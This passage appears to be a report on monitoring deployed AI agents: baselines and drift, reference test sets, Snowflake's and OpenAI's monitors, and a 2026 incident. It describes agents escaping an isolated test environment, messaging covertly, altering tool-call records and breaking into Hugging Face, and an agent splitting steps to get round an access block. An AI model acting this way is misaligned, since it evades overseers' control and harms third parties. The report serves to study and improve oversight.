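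Even so, the case shows that an agent's tool use can change substantially while its model stays the same. Paixão and colleagues report that tokens per task rose by about 70 per cent across 35 releases of another coding agent, Qwen Code, with the model kept fixed.

Changing the model can have an even larger effect on some calls and almost none on others. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in the same agent program on 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments. GPT-5.4 searched its records of earlier tasks 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. Both made between 13 and 14 calls per task to the environment, so a baseline for environment calls alone would barely show the change of model.

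The team also changed the environments without telling the agents, for example by moving resources or altering the rules. Agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before a change and 12.70 on the first affected task, but the average had fallen to 11.21 by the fourth. Such a short disturbance would barely show in an average over 100 runs.

The agents' memory recovered more slowly. Across 487 cases where an agent had correctly recorded the old information, agents had replaced 21.5 per cent of the outdated content after the first affected task and 64.6 per cent after the fourth. These agents' activity can therefore look nearly normal again while about a third of the outdated information is still in memory. Each model completed each series of tasks only once with its memory, so small differences between models may be noise.

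### When should a baseline change?

A fixed baseline raises false alarms as the work changes, such as when returns increase every January. A rolling baseline adapts to the season, but a slow decline also becomes part of the baseline, as with the agent in the earlier example that skipped slightly more policy checks each week.

Keeping a fixed baseline as well helps, but it can still reveal the change late. Suppose refusals fall by one per 100 runs each week, from 30 in the baseline period to 15 after 15 weeks. The p-value for a comparison with the baseline period first falls below 0.05 in week 12. By then, if the mix of customers hasn't changed, the agent is wrongly paying 12 of every 100 customers.

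Updating the baseline at that point could make things worse. If the shop adopted the 75–15–10 mix as normal and the agent later returned to 60–30–10, chi-squared would again be 6.67, and the alarm would go off because the agent had recovered. Contamination affects a list of known sequences faster, because a single unreviewed L R M run adds that sequence to the list and the next one passes.

An operator can keep a separate baseline for each combination of model, prompt and tools, and record when each one applied. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version of this for model changes. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, builds a new one, and returns the agent to service only after it passes validation. This is reasonable for an agent that moves large sums, but it would be unworkable for software with two releases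 a day unless the operator stays on one release and updates at planned intervals. It also can't respond to unannounced updates.

**A fixed reference set of tasks.** Running the same requests on the old and new versions removes the effect of changing customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the method of retrieving documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions t and t + 1:

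D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a human. If D is 8 per cent on 50 old refund requests, staff have four cases to inspect, some of which may be improvements. They should also run the old version twice, because it may disagree with itself on just as many. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) accepts a new model only if the difference stays within this normal variation on every measure.

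A reference set can still miss a fault. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop. If success fell from 80 to 77 per cent, an ordinary comparison would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if results were compared task by task. The tests also have to match real use. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and many of Anthropic's staff weren't using the public version.

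Tests can also miss gradual change if they use different settings from the deployed agent. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, with a rising share of harmful examples. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tests with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, could miss this kind of decline. *RADE* also recommends testing with a fresh set of requests alongside the permanent one, since old requests gradually become less typical.

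A person should read and approve a sample of runs before a new period becomes the baseline, including some from each sequence that has become more or less common. For the refund shop, the reviewer would check whether the extra refunds went to customers who were entitled to them. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen runs and finds no fault, then by the rule of three the share of bad runs could still be as high as about 5 per cent, which may be too high for payments.

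A gradual rollout, which Anthropic now plans for any change that might reduce quality, gives the reviewer better evidence. If the shop sends a random tenth of its requests to the new version and the rest to the old one during the same week, both versions get the same mix of customers, apart from chance. If their refusal rates then differ by more than chance would explain, the version must be the cause, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the difference is an improvement.

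## What have monitors of deployed agents found and missed?

In tests, researchers know which runs are bad, so they can count how many a detector misses. Companies that monitor deployed agents usually review only the runs their monitor flags. They can therefore report how many alerts were real, but rarely how many bad runs raised no alert. One serious miss became public in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

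### How many alerts are real?

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built a detector that looks for people using agents for cyber attacks or other unauthorised work. The detector puts the recorded events of a session in order, splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, and sends suspicious ones to a second stage for closer assessment. Snowflake ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

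| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Reviewers read 29 sessions for every confirmed detection. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8 per cent. The 21 confirmed cases include attempts that Snowflake's systems blocked, so the figure does not measure harm.

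Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. A security engineer looking for weaknesses runs many of the same commands as an attacker, and an engineer repairing a broken service may test logins and retry calls that the system refused. The refund shop would have the same problem if a developer asked the agent to attempt a refund without a policy check, to confirm that the system blocks it. The trace would look like a real fault, and it might not record that the developer had permission.

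Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence could replace this kind of context. It now plans to give reviewers clearer evidence of who owned the task, what they had authorised, what they asked for and what effect the agent's actions had.

The review covers only flagged sessions, so it can't be used to estimate recall. The 21 confirmed cases could be nearly all the bad sessions in the data or a small fraction of them. The false positive rate also can't be calculated without the total number of sessions. The 561 false alarms would give a rate of about 5.6 per cent if there were 10,000 sessions, but about 0.06 per cent if there were a million. Snowflake warns that the results don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used conservative criteria.

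In its plans for the next phase, Snowflake also mentions 98.2 per cent accuracy with fast decision models, but it doesn't describe the test, and accuracy means little when bad sessions are rare.

Alerts that nobody has reviewed are weaker evidence still. According to Techzine, Codenotary's commercial monitoring platform for agents, AgentMon, covers more than three million interactions a day, and about 7 per cent of them, or some 210,000, trigger a detection. These detections range from exposed passwords to heavy token use and repeated retries, which may cost money without being faults. Codenotary attributes most of them to unsafe or unexpected behaviour by agents within legitimate workflows, but Snowflake's review shows how easily authorised work can be mistaken for such behaviour.

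If 3.4 per cent of Codenotary's alerts were real, as in Snowflake's review, the real alerts would make up about 0.24 per cent of interactions. There is no reason to expect the two products to have the same precision, but the calculation shows how much the number of alerts can differ from the number of faults. The true fault rate could also be above 7 per cent if AgentMon misses enough faults.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

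OpenAI has monitored far more runs and reported far fewer alerts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an account that the company published in March 2026. The monitor is an LLM judge based on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it reviews the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, for actions that conflict with the user's intent or the company's rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level. The judge compares runs with stated intentions and policies rather than with statistics from past runs, so its results are not evidence for or against learned baselines.

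In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to review. Many came from staff who were provoking bad behaviour to test OpenAI's defences. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which the company reserves for problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues a plan of its own. These figures don't give the monitor's precision, because they don't separate confirmed faults from false alarms.

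One alert shows why it helps to read the whole run. An agent received an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it. It split the work into small steps so that none looked suspicious, and eventually switched to a method that followed the rules. A monitor that scored each call separately or checked only the final result could easily have missed this. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't eliminate them.

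The best evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, and conspicuous behaviour is probably easier for the monitor to detect too, so both could miss a subtler fault. If there were only 30 reports, flagging all of them would still be compatible with missing 10 per cent of such cases.

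According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how many bad runs the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

No run reached the highest level, but how reassuring that is therefore depends on the monitor's recall, which nobody knows. Suppose the monitor covered 20 million independent runs. If it would have caught every case of scheming, the rate is probably below 1 in 6.7 million. If it would have caught only a tenth of them, that upper limit rises to about 1 in 670,000. If it can't recognise some kind of scheming at all, the lack of alerts doesn't limit how common that kind could be.

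Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Out of 20 million runs, that could still be nearly 20,000. More importantly, the percentage covers only internal coding agents. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than research, where the serious incident happened four months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

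In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed this, and saw an agent using an improvised message board |
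| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, but staff on call advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Had taken control of an internal software service, which failed | An alert led staff to take the service offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
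| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI identified its own agents about nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

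The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, and at first staff had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. They found the connection the next day, when login credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That describes the 19 July alert, but the later report mentions no alert during the attack on Hugging Face.

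Hugging Face did better, at least once the agents were inside its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system in which a language model sorts through security records for meaningful signals. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used other language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The agents had already obtained internal credentials when Hugging Face stopped them. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. One successful detection doesn't show how often the same system would catch other attacks.

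Some of OpenAI's earlier tools had worked, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In two of these cases, a more sensitive detector would not have solved the problem. On 27 June, the security tool raised a correct alert and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the run continued. A table of test results would count this as a success for the detector. After the alert on 5 July, staff repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

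### What the stored records later showed

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

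The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This was strong evidence of the problem, and a monitor that read the stored transcripts promptly could have found it.

A learned baseline might have been less useful. The message board was in one part of an internal service's storage, and the researchers judged that fewer than 5 per cent of the other entries there came from ordinary use. A baseline learned from those entries would have treated misuse as normal and flagged the few agents that used the service properly. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so even a baseline from June would have included some of this behaviour.

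Other comparisons might have worked. OpenAI later found that agents' unauthorised probing of its infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs for the main model involved. Regular counts of such behaviour could have revealed the increase during training. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Staff with limited time could therefore have found much of the activity by checking runs on these tasks first.

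Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that together they cover a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the message board. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had altered, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the system had run. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments with such alterations, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

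OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may have meant different logs or runs from those METR examined. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so they couldn't resolve the difference. If agents can alter their own traces, a monitor also needs records from outside the agent, such as the system calls discussed earlier.

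The investigation was also too expensive to be a model for routine monitoring. The researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although this included work on the messages. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these agents sometimes missed data or interpreted it too charitably. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore good estimates rather than exact counts.

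METR's findings can't show what share of incidents OpenAI's monitors detect. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of this incident, so the transcripts contain no evidence about incidents that nobody has discovered. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It has also added sensors on its machines and decoys that reveal intruders, and is building a way to stop all runs of a particular evaluation at once. (The "common monitoring baseline" in its plans is a minimum level of monitoring, not a model of expected behaviour.)

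The most important change may be in how staff respond. The monitoring system is now meant to notify them within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. In June, the run continued even though staff knew the alert was real. This rule makes sense for rare and severe alerts, but with precision as low as in Snowflake's review, it would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

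OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both claims are plausible because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its search for this behaviour with hindsight. It also gives no false positive rate for ordinary research runs, which matters because an early page would have helped only if staff had trusted it enough to stop the evaluation.

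### Do security teams know what is normal?

Few companies have published results this detailed, so surveys are the main source on how common baselines are. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, published a survey in November 2026 of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6 per cent had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents.

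Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half of the respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. Only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2 per cent for user sign-ins.

Some other answers are hard to reconcile with these. 87 per cent said that behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation. They may have been thinking mainly of human users. But about 72 per cent said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software accounts, including agents, than by people, although fewer of them had baselines for such accounts.

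The survey measures what security teams believe about their monitoring, so it can't show how well that monitoring works. A team whose detector missed every bad run might call it "extremely effective" because the team wouldn't know about the misses. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in showing that security teams need more monitoring.

The respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines, which fits Snowflake's experience. Just over half said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents gained administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first commands.

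Linking network traffic to the right agent is especially hard when the agent is short-lived. One security chief, cited by Help Net Security, gave the example of AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine.

Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies don't have a good list of their agents or clear rules for managing them. She recommends giving each agent an owner who defines its normal behaviour. This would also help with false alarms like those Snowflake found, because a reviewer who can't tell from the trace whether the work was authorised could ask the owner.
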